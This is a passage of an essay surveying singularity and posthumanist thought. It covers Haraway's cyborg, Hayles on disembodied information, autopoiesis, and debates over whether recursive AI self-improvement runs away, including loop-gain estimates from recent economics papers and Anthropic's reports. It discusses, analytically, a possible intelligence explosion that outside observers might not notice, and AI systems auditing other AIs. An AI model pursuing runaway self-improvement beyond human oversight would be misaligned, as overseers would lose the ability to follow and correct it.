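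Taken at face value, this shows that debate is a good way to reason, even for one system. But all the voices come from one network with one set of weights, so it does not show that a society of agents must surpass a single mind. Good's ultraintelligent machine could argue with itself too. The two pictures are also compatible, because a thousand copies of a machine, all designing its successor, would be both a society and an intelligence explosion.

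Evidence about real societies of agents is thinner. Evans and colleagues call Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, an early glimpse of what is coming. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls it "a uniquely messy corpus" and warns that the supposed agents on a similar site for research papers might be one program's helpers or people posing as agents. Talk among agents also proves little by itself. A better test would compare a group of agents with the best single agent on the same problems, using the same total computing power.

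Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, people would make up less than 1 per cent of the participants. Evans and colleagues still want humans to stay in the loop, and they look to institutions to keep them there. A court works because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them, and they propose similar roles for people and agents, with some AI systems auditing others. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for bias. The proposal is a concrete answer to Spencer's question about whom the larger system is for, but they report no trial of it.

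## The posthuman as the end of humanism

Turchin expected people to join a larger system, whereas critical posthumanists think people have always belonged to one, made up of bodies, tools, language and other living things. They think the humanist picture of "man" is ending, not the human species.

### Hassan's Prometheus and Haraway's cyborg

Tabbi (2024), in *Mary Shelley's Modern and Shelley Jackson's Postmodern Prometheus*, reports wide agreement that the critic Ihab Hassan coined the term "posthumanism". Hassan used it in "Prometheus as Performer", a talk on postmodern culture that The Georgia Review printed in 1977, where he wrote that "five hundred years of humanism may be coming to an end". He took Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to people, as an image of a mind divided between imagination and science. Hassan did not know whether artificial intelligences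 would replace the human brain, correct it or only extend it, but he was sure that they were already changing people's idea of what a human being is.

Donna Haraway, an American historian of science who trained as a biologist, gave critical posthumanism its best-known figure. Haraway (1985), in *A Manifesto for Cyborgs*, took over the word that Clynes and Kline had coined for an astronaut with built-in controls. Her cyborg is also a hybrid of machine and organism, but it is "a creature of social reality as well as a creature of fiction". She used it to describe how people already live and to imagine how they might live differently. She argued that three boundaries had broken down in American scientific culture:

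- **Human and animal.** Haraway thought that neither language, tool use, social behaviour nor mental life convincingly separated people from other animals any longer.
- **Organism and machine.** Older machines did nothing on their own, whereas newer ones seemed to move and even design themselves.
- **Physical and non-physical.** Microelectronic devices had become almost invisible, and what mattered about them was the signals they carried.

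The evidence is best for the blurring of the first boundary, between humans and animals, since chimpanzees, for example, make tools. But the difference between humans and other animals can remain large even if the boundary is blurred, and no other animal writes books. The third claim, that the boundary between the physical and the non-physical has blurred, is the weakest, because a chip is a physical object, and Haraway herself drew attention to the women in Asian factories who assembled chips.

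Haraway thought Western culture relied on pairs such as self and other, culture and nature, and male and female, in which one side dominates the other. If the boundaries between them are not fixed, nobody can claim a natural right to dominate, and feminists cannot appeal to a natural womanhood that all women share. Haraway therefore proposed coalitions based on affinity instead of identity. Her example was "women of color", a group whose members do not share a single origin or experience but can choose to act together.

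Haraway admitted that cyborgs were the offspring of militarism and capitalism, but added that illegitimate offspring "are often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins." Some feminists rejected technology in the name of nature, and she answered them in the manifesto's last line: "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess." An arms manufacturer could accept all three of the boundary breakdowns she described, so her politics does not follow from them. She called the cyborg an ironic myth and did not claim to have proved anything with it. Political experience would have to show whether the coalitions she proposed work.

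### How information lost its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles began her history of cybernetics after reading about Moravec's operation for moving a mind into a computer. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) calls the operation a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare. She wanted to know how an intelligent man could believe that the move would leave a mind unchanged.

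Part of her answer is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is the man and which is the woman. In another version, the judge tries to tell a human from a machine. The judge sees only words, so the players' bodies cannot affect the decision. Hayles regards Moravec's operation as the logical successor to this test. Turing wanted to show that a machine could think, while Moravec wanted to show that it could hold a human consciousness.

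The larger part of her answer is the way engineers chose to measure information. In Claude Shannon's theory, a message that had probability p carries

log₂(1/p)

bits. A gambler who names one of 32 equally likely horses sends 5 bits, one for each yes-or-no choice. If half of all gamblers name the favourite, that message carries only 1 bit. The formula takes no account of what a message means. "It's raining" is news to someone in a windowless office and a joke to someone who is already drenched, but Shannon wanted a measure that gave it the same value in both places.

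The British researcher Donald MacKay offered the Macy conferences a different theory of information. He wanted to measure information by the change it made in the receiver's mind, which would connect it with meaning. He also counted the information that tells a receiver how to take a message, for example as a joke. But nobody could measure such changes, because an observer would have to examine the receiver's mind. Doing so would change the observer's own mind, which a second observer would then have to examine. American engineers adopted Shannon's definition because they could calculate with it.

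Shannon warned the group not to apply his theory too broadly. When Alex Bavelas spoke about communication in groups, Shannon replied that he saw no close connection between that subject and information as engineers used the word. Hayles concludes that Shannon had good engineering reasons for separating information from its context, and that Moravec then applied the theory outside the context it was made for.

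Her second example is the logical model of nerve cells that McCulloch built with Pitts. In 1947 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber objected that a robot might behave like a nervous system but use different methods. McCulloch answered that his theory was general enough to fit both. Hayles calls this sort of move the "Platonic backhand". A theorist abstracts a simple model from messy things, which is legitimate, but then treats the model as the reality and the things as imperfect copies of it. She adds that McCulloch resisted this, because he always insisted that his neurons were physical.

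Hayles ends her account of the conferences with Janet Freed, the assistant who oversaw their transcripts. Freed and her staff had to make out unfamiliar words on noisy recordings, and the organiser told them to listen only twice. The men at the table could imagine that their words got into books by themselves, but Hayles supposes that Freed knew from her aching back that information never travels without a body.

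### Three periods

Hayles divides the history of cybernetics into three periods:

| Period | Central idea | Main episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1960 | Homeostasis | The Macy conferences |
| 1960–1980 | Reflexivity | The frog's eye and the theory of autopoiesis |
| 1980 to the 1990s | Virtuality | Artificial life |

Reflexivity means that whatever produced a system becomes part of the system, as in M. C. Escher's drawing of two hands drawing each other. Hayles uses "virtuality" to mean the widespread perception that patterns of information run through all material things. She thinks the change from one period to the next was gradual, and that old ideas linger like the stitches moulded into her car's vinyl dashboard, which hold nothing together.

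Artificial life is the attempt to make computer programs evolve. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with copies of an 80-instruction program that could reproduce itself, and allowed errors in the copies. Shorter programs soon appeared, including "parasites" of 45 instructions that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Some researchers said that such programs were alive. Hayles points out that this makes sense only to someone who already believes that life is essentially a code.

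### The self that Wiener wanted to keep

Hayles takes her account of the humanist self from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who wrote that the liberal tradition sees a person as "the proprietor of his own person or capacities, owing nothing to society for them". Wiener valued this self-governing individual, and Hayles argues that he wanted to make machines in its image. But his theory threatened this idea of the self. Gregory Bateson used to ask his students whether a blind man's cane is part of the man. If a system extends as far as its feedback loops, the cane is part of the man while he walks, and his boundary lies beyond his skin.

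In the last chapter of the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener asks how messages hold societies together and imagines himself alone in the woods with an "intelligent savage", learning to communicate without a common language. He then declines to extend cybernetics to the social sciences. Hayles reads this as an anxious retreat from a science that might dissolve the individual, and she finds erotic anxiety in it as well.

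Wiener's stated reasons were plainer. Besides his usual objection to social statistics, he thought that observers disturb the societies they study. Hayles's psychological reading is hard to test, and it resembles the method of Lawrence Kubie, a psychoanalyst at the Macy conferences who infuriated his colleagues by treating their objections as signs of unconscious resistance. But the conflict she describes remains whatever Wiener's state of mind. Nothing in his theory explains why a person should end at the skin, yet his objection to using people as cogs assumes individuals with purposes of their own.

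Hayles also argues that Moravec is closer to the humanists than he appears. The liberal self owned its body as one owns property, but was not identical with it. Moravec takes this separation to its extreme by imagining a mind that can leave its brain behind.

Hayles is less fair to Moravec when she objects that information always needs a medium. He agreed, since his patient wakes up in a computer with a new body. He also expected transferred minds to change greatly later. To refute him, Hayles would have to show that the first change of medium already alters or destroys the mind. Her history explains why people came to doubt that it does, but doesn't show that they were wrong.

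### The posthuman Hayles would accept

Hayles uses "posthuman" for a point of view that she partly rejects. On this view, the pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, consciousness is a small part of what goes on in a person, and the body is the first prosthesis we learn to use. The central claim is that people and intelligent machines can fit together seamlessly.

Hayles was becoming posthuman in this sense herself. She had begun to think of herself as a collection of parts with separate aims, and caught herself saying that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted her to go to the shops. She also warned against taking the "we" in her title too literally, citing a figure that 70 per cent of the world's people had never made a telephone call.

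Hayles does not want the liberal self back, because she associates it with domination and with treating white European men as the model for everybody. Her nightmare is a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". She would accept a posthuman that uses information technology without dreaming of unlimited power or of immortality outside the body, and that recognizes that human life is finite and depends on a complicated material world. She leaves open how much of the liberal self's agency and choice can survive in it. This is a serious gap, since a person needs both to refuse an unwanted technology.

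### Putting the observer into the system

In 1976 Bateson drew two diagrams for the writer Stewart Brand. In the first, the engineer stands outside a box containing a feedback loop. In the second, a larger box encloses the first box and the names "Wiener, Bateson, Mead". The second diagram illustrates second-order cybernetics, in which the people who study a system are considered part of it.

Heinz von Foerster, who helped formulate the doomsday equation and edit the Macy transcripts, did the most to develop this idea. Hayles dates its beginning to 1960, when von Foerster wrote the earliest essay in his book *Observing Systems*. The title can mean either the study of systems or systems that observe.

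Von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output, as a good vending machine does. He used this idea to criticise behaviourists, psychologists who explained animals by their responses to stimuli. Someone who trains a rat to press a lever on a signal has made the rat behave like a trivial machine. He thought the experiment demonstrated the experimenter's skill and revealed little about rats.

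Von Foerster was less successful against the belief that only oneself exists. He argued that a man who thinks he has imagined everyone else must admit that the people he imagines could think the same about him. He illustrated this with a man in a bowler hat who has another such man in his head, and so on. As Hayles notes, he ended this regress only by asserting that the world is real, which he had set out to prove.

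The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana provided a fuller theory. In 1959 he, Jerome Lettvin, McCulloch and Pitts published "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". They recorded the signals from a frog's eye while they moved objects in front of it. Small objects moving quickly and jerkily produced strong responses, while large, slow ones produced little or none. The eye had already filtered what the brain would receive, responding most strongly to things that move like flies, which is why a frog will starve among motionless dead flies.

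When Maturana later studied colour vision, he and his colleagues could match the activity of an animal's nerves with the animal's experience of colour, but not with the colours of objects. He concluded that perception does not copy an outside world.

Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela built a theory of life on this conclusion. A cell makes the molecules it is made of, including those of the membrane that holds it together. Maturana and Varela called this circular process autopoiesis, or self-making, and argued that it distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. A girl's body changes as she grows, but the circular process continues until she dies. Outside events can trigger changes in such a system, but the system's own structure determines what those changes will be, just as pushing a button may ring a bell or open a gate, depending on the wiring.

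Maturana and Varela held that goals, information and genetic codes exist only in an observer's description. On this view, a car that will not start is doing what its present structure makes it do, and the failure exists only in the driver's description. The observer had been part of cybernetics from the start, since Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose in 1943 by how an observer may interpret behaviour. However, they did not examine their own role as observers.

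Under this theory, Ashby's homeostat is not alive, because it keeps its needles steady but does not make its own components. Maturana complained that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine imitated biologists' descriptions of a cell rather than what a cell does. Yet he and Varela saw no reason why people could not build a living machine.

The frog experiment supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, that an eye selects and interprets. But the researchers could discover this only because they knew the size and speed of the objects independently of the frog. Maturana later acknowledged that he and Lettvin had assumed an objective world in their research. The frog's selectiveness is also useful only because there are real flies to catch.

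### Wolfe and the break with transhumanism

The American literary theorist Cary Wolfe used autopoiesis to separate posthumanism from transhumanism in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010). He relied heavily on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who had extended the theory from cells to minds and societies. For Luhmann, a mind consists of thoughts that lead to further thoughts, and a society of communications that lead to further communications. In this view, a speaker cannot put a thought into a listener's head and can only say something that triggers one of the listener's own.

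Wolfe concludes from this that every observer, human or not, has a blind spot, because it cannot examine its own way of looking while it looks at the world. He also concludes that people think with the help of a language that none of them made or controls. For both reasons, he argues, "man" cannot be the independent author of his own thoughts. However, a closed system that determines its own responses sounds rather like the self-governing individual Wolfe wants to leave behind.

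Transhumanists want people to reason better, live longer and have more control over their lives. These are humanist aims, and Bostrom himself traces transhumanism back to the Enlightenment. Wolfe therefore calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism. His own posthumanism comes both before and after humanism, because people depended on bodies, tools and language long before anyone described humans as independent, and modern science and technology have made this dependence harder to ignore.

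The two sides also argue differently about who deserves moral concern. An advocate of animal rights may say that chimpanzees should have rights because they resemble us. Wolfe objects that this keeps humans as the standard. The same objection applies to Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama, which extends dignity to posthumans with suitable capacities. Kazakova and Safonova's *The image of Prometheus in the context of trans- and posthumanist thought* describes a similar split over Prometheus, Hassan's hero. Transhumanists cite him to justify enhancing people, while posthumanists cite him to criticise putting humanity at the centre of everything.

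Calling transhumanism humanist does not refute it. Someone can accept everything Wolfe says about language and blind spots and still want another century of health. Critical posthumanists also use humanist standards when they condemn domination, which is wrong partly because it overrides what its victims want.

### From bacteria to chatbots

Hayles later softened the contrast between bodies and information. In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she kept her commitment to embodiment but wanted to go beyond a "binary view".

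Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, goes further and proposes an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers people, other living things and some computers. She had earlier defined cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, which recalls MacKay. By this definition, a bacterium that swims towards food has cognition although it is not conscious. Larsen (2026), in a review of the book, describes Hayles's views as panpsychic, meaning that mind is present throughout nature. This description is too broad, because the framework includes only some computers.

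Hayles, who criticized Moravec, now credits machines with cognition. This is consistent with her 1999 argument that thought takes its particular character from the body that does the thinking. On this view, a computer can think in its own way even if it cannot house a human mind. Her new book includes a chapter on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

Hayles blames human arrogance for much of the ecological crisis and wants people to see themselves as partners of other cognisers. Yet she also considers humans the only species able to prevent a global collapse. This gives them a special responsibility, so her framework still leaves some reason to treat humans as a special case.

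### A theory of the self and the arrival of machines

A believer in the singularity can accept nearly all of this without changing their mind. Good's argument requires only that machines become better than people at designing machines, whether people are self-governing individuals, cyborgs or closed systems with blind spots. Adopting Hayles's view of the self would not change how fast computers run. Telling people that they are already posthuman may even distract them from asking whether something far more capable is coming.

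Critical posthumanists can concede that they have no forecast, as Hassan did in effect in 1977, and reply that other people's forecasts contain a theory of the self. Kurzweil, for example, compared the computers of 2045 with ten billion separate brains. Near the end of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles discusses Edwin Hutchins's anthropological study of navigation on a naval ship. The crew found their position with charts, instruments and a division of labour, and no single sailor did all the thinking. Hayles concludes that modern people can think in more sophisticated ways than cave dwellers because they have built smarter surroundings, not because their brains are better. If she is right, humanity thinks with its libraries, laboratories and computers, so a machine that outperforms one unaided brain has not yet outperformed humanity.

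This reply raises the standard for a superhuman machine, but it does not show that the standard is impossible to meet. Machines can use libraries and laboratories too. The history of "bodiless" information does not rule out such a machine either, because an assumption that engineers adopted for convenience may still be true. GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs without a human body, although it learned to do so from text that people with bodies had written.

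## Does self-improvement run away or level off?

People who write about the singularity and the posthuman disagree about whether self-improving machines would far surpass human ability or level off, and whether anyone can steer or stop the process. They also disagree about whether a person is a pattern that could move from a brain to a computer, as Moravec believed, and about how much these ideas owe to cybernetics.

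Whether self-improvement runs away is a question about feedback, like whether a microphone near its own loudspeaker will howl. Suppose engineers make an AI system one unit better at AI research, and the better system then helps to produce a further gain of g units. That gain produces another of g × g units, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

If g, which engineers call the loop gain, is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table adds up the gains for three values of g.

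| Loop gain | After 3 gains | After 10 gains | After 50 gains | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

After three gains, a loop that will level off at 10 looks much like one that never will. When g, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is near 1, small changes in it greatly affect the total. At 0.9 the total is ten times the original gain, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times, so a process that levels off can still change the world.

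The formula assumes that g is the same in every round. Good took for granted that g would be high enough, and most of the later debate is about whether it would be and for how long.

### Shorter and shorter generations

The table doesn't show how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, a loop gain of 1.1 gives only exponential growth. Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the rounds get shorter.

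Chalmers quotes a version of this idea from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, and at some point AI systems start doing the work. Their speed doubles after two years. They then do the next two years' work in one year, and the next in six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Chalmers supposes that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, and less than two days of the four years remain. He accepts that physical limits would keep both speed and intelligence finite.

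However, short generations cannot make up for a weak feedback loop. If each gain in intelligence is half the one before, intelligence levels off, even though infinitely many generations still fit into four years.

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out a fuller model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines that do a scientist's work. All the human computer scientists together make 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

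dc/dt = Rx
d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, money buys more artificial scientists when computing is cheap. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. Its price was halving about every four years, which makes the constant A equal to (ln 2)/4. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, as population did in the doomsday equation. Its size then reaches infinity at a finite date, no matter how much is spent.

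Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the whole community. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985, but $100 million forty years later. If people spent $10 million a year from that point, c would become infinite in about 11 years. At $100 million a year it would take about four and a half years, and at $1 million a year about 21.

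He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. He also knew that nobody had yet made self-improvement work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not devise good rules for itself.

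### What Chalmers needs

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion without infinities or a precise date. He has three premises:

1. People will build an AI system of at least human level within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

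Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, his term for disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to halt AI research. A defeater has to stop people or machines from using an ability they have. If the term covered anything that prevents a singularity, he would only be claiming that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is almost empty. If machines lacked the ability to design much better machines, his argument would be wrong.

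The premise about exceeding human intelligence depends on reaching the human level by an extendible method, meaning one that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent either. He expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far he has been right, since engineers have repeatedly improved AI systems with better training methods, more data and more computing power.

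For the last premise, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption and admits it may fail. But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. Returns could then diminish sharply, and people would still face a superintelligence. This is a good answer to the objection that no growth goes on forever.

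He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. One ability, such as programming, only has to improve itself and raise other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Some abilities might not improve with it. He finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would explode than the capacity to be happy.

### Harder ideas and cheaper researchers

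The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh expects superhuman machines but not runaway self-improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at tasks. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had greatly improved speech recognition by then. But a program that recognised speech better was no better at designing learning algorithms, which people still had to do.

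He was right about those programs. But the leading AI systems of 2026 write software and run experiments, including some used to build their successors, so being good at their task now partly means being good at improvement. His distinction still explains why a high test score reveals little about the loop gain.

Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. If each improvement is half the last, he writes, a system will never more than double its intelligence. The limit is exactly double if the first improvement is half the starting level, and lower if the first improvement is smaller.

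Walsh also argues from computational complexity. The work in some problems doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. He concedes that much of AI consists of finding good rather than perfect answers to such problems. People face the same limits, so the limits do not show how far machines could get ahead of people.

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he objects to the speed of growth that follows. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, the same growth takes less than 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. His objection is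 fair against Bostrom's model but weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades for each step.

Thorstad's best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies put in far more labour and money. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18.

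This contradicts Solomonoff's second equation. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they improved at about the same rate as before.

The same history also suggests a reply to Thorstad. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies a chip's power by about 3 million. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, a fixed budget would have paid for roughly 3 million times as many of them by the end, when 18 times as many were enough to keep up the pace. Unlike human researchers, machine researchers would become cheaper as their discoveries improved the chips, so their numbers could grow faster than the problems get harder.

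The calculation overstates how much the machines would speed up chip research, which also needs factories, materials and experiments. If thinking takes up half the time in a research project, machines that think instantly will only double its speed, just as a computer could never have made Licklider's work more than 6.7 times faster. The loop gain would also fall as the machines improved, because each improvement would save less time than the one before.

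### Who would notice?

Hutter concludes that perhaps nobody would see an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds living in a computer. If engineers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants will notice only that the world outside has slowed down. People outside will see events go by too fast to follow. Eventually they may be unable to tell the society from random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random.

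This is most convincing for what Hutter calls an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers. In an outward explosion, the computers spread and people have to compete with them for materials, which people would notice even without understanding the machines. Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms.

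Hutter raises a more basic problem about measurement. In a world where the only activity was tic-tac-toe, a perfect player could not improve, however fast it ran. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can find it. Suppose a chess program's skill I rises steadily from 0 to the maximum of 1. Someone could equally well measure the same performance as 1/(1 − I), which is 2 when I is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999, and goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Walsh similarly objects that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

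A formal measure of intelligence that Hutter helped develop also has a maximum, but he sees no good argument that humans are close to it. The real world is much richer than chess, so intelligence may be able to rise far above the human level. Whether that rise counts as an "explosion" depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### A first estimate of the loop gain

One way to avoid the problem of scale is to trace the feedback loop back to its starting point. If a 10 per cent gain in research productivity leads to better AI, which then raises research productivity by a further 5 per cent, the loop gain is about 0.5, regardless of the scale used to measure the AI.

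Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the loop in roughly this way. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, and most of his co-authors are economists. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computers. It could do so if the product of three quantities is more than 1:

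- **The return to research.** Each year AI developers need about a third as much computing power to train a system of a given ability, so the efficiency of their algorithms triples. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The economists divide one growth rate by the other and get 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. When efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points.
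- **The effect of better AI on research.** Nobody has measured this well.

The first two quantities multiply to 6.5, so for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

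Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of recent gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the loop gain about 0.56. On these figures, AI's help with research more than doubles the effect of other improvements, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3, but is not enough to make improvement self-sustaining.

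The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also depends on experiments that don't speed up when programmers work faster. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would put the loop gain at only about 0.28.

Other uncertainties push the estimate up. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

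An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made research only 20 per cent more productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent rate would then be about 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their work is good evidence that nobody has yet shown a runaway, but it only weakly supports the claim that the loop gain is safely below 1.

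### Spurts and spillovers

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI system, and machines are good at improving only one of them. Even if the machines reduce the cost of that process to nothing, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other process.

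A similar split could appear between abilities. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, so they might become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at messier work. Chalmers allowed for this possibility, in which programming ability explodes but some other abilities do not follow. The economists think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

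Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This financial loop adds to the feedback from research but is slower, because companies have to build data centres and find power for them.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes account of both strengthening and weakening with a "reproduction number", like the average number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic. It is

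share that gets through × strength of feedback / growth in difficulty

The share that gets through is the fraction of a potential gain that survives testing and reaches the next AI system. The effects of an improvement in AI grow while their reproduction number is above 1, as an epidemic does.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios the strength of feedback is always 3. Ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of present methods:

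| Ability | Share that gets through | Growth in difficulty | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

The reproduction number passes 1 as more of the machines' work gets through, then falls again as the remaining problems get harder. This short episode helps cut the time to human-level AI, which Burtsev places at 0.5, from 24 years to about 13. In another scenario the number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mathematics and does not offer the dates as forecasts. A new method could raise the limit and start another episode.

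### Fast progress without a runaway

The speed of progress is poor evidence of whether the loop gain is above or below 1. More money and more chips also produce rapid progress, and progress can be slow even when the gain is above 1. If each development cycle takes half a year and the gain is 1.1, the effect of an improvement takes more than three and a half years to double. Burtsev concludes that a runaway might at first look like ordinary acceleration.

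Anthropic's own evidence is hard to interpret. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. In a system card published the same month, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude may also help with work that it doesn't lead, and cheap machine labour makes it worth trying experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent shows how quickly machines are taking over research tasks, but it is weak evidence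 of how much faster the next model will arrive.

Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, without clearly accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this growth should add about 17 points a year by their figures, so the index has risen no faster than expected from those two trends. But machines may have contributed to the gain in efficiency, so the steady rise does not show that the feedback is weak.

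### What would show a loop gain above 1

The most direct test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company. Some research teams would use the newest model and others its predecessor, with equal staff and the same chips, and the company would compare their progress on real training problems. If an extra index point regularly made teams at least 15 per cent more productive, the loop gain would be above 1, given the economists' other estimates.

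Companies could make those estimates much firmer by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used for each model since 2024 and how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Without these figures, nobody can say whether the return to research is 1 or 2, and the threshold depends on that return.

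A shortage of chips would provide another test. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing and AI still improved faster each year, the feedback must be sustaining the acceleration. If progress slowed, the loop gain would be below 1, at least under those conditions. Researchers would have to repeat these tests with each new generation of models, because an estimate from 2026 may not apply a year later.

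Measuring the loop gain would also require looking beyond a single company. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and another 0.4 times as large at a rival that copies it, and the rival's improvements have the same effects in return. The loop gain for the two together is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, improvement can run away across the pair, even though a trial inside either company would measure a gain of only 0.7, which is too low for that company to run away alone.

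## Is a person a pattern that can change bodies?

If machines leave human intelligence far behind, people might still keep up by becoming machines. Moravec hoped to do this by surgery, and Turchin and Joslyn thought a person's organisation might survive a complete change of material. Both hopes rest on the pattern view, which holds that a person is a pattern of organisation and not the matter that carries it. Wiener relied on the same idea when he imagined telegraphing a man. In steps, the argument runs:

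1. The body replaces its matter throughout life.
2. The person survives this.
3. A person can therefore survive without keeping the same matter.
4. The organisation of the body and brain does persist.
5. Organisation is therefore all that survival requires.
6. A computer could carry the same organisation as a brain.
7. A person could therefore survive in a computer.

The fifth step goes from "persists through gradual change" to "can be copied". In ordinary life, new matter joins a structure that older matter still holds together. A copy gets all its matter at once, and only the instructions come from the original. Wiener compared a person to a whirlpool. If an engineer measured a whirlpool and made one of the same shape in another river, it would be a second whirlpool.

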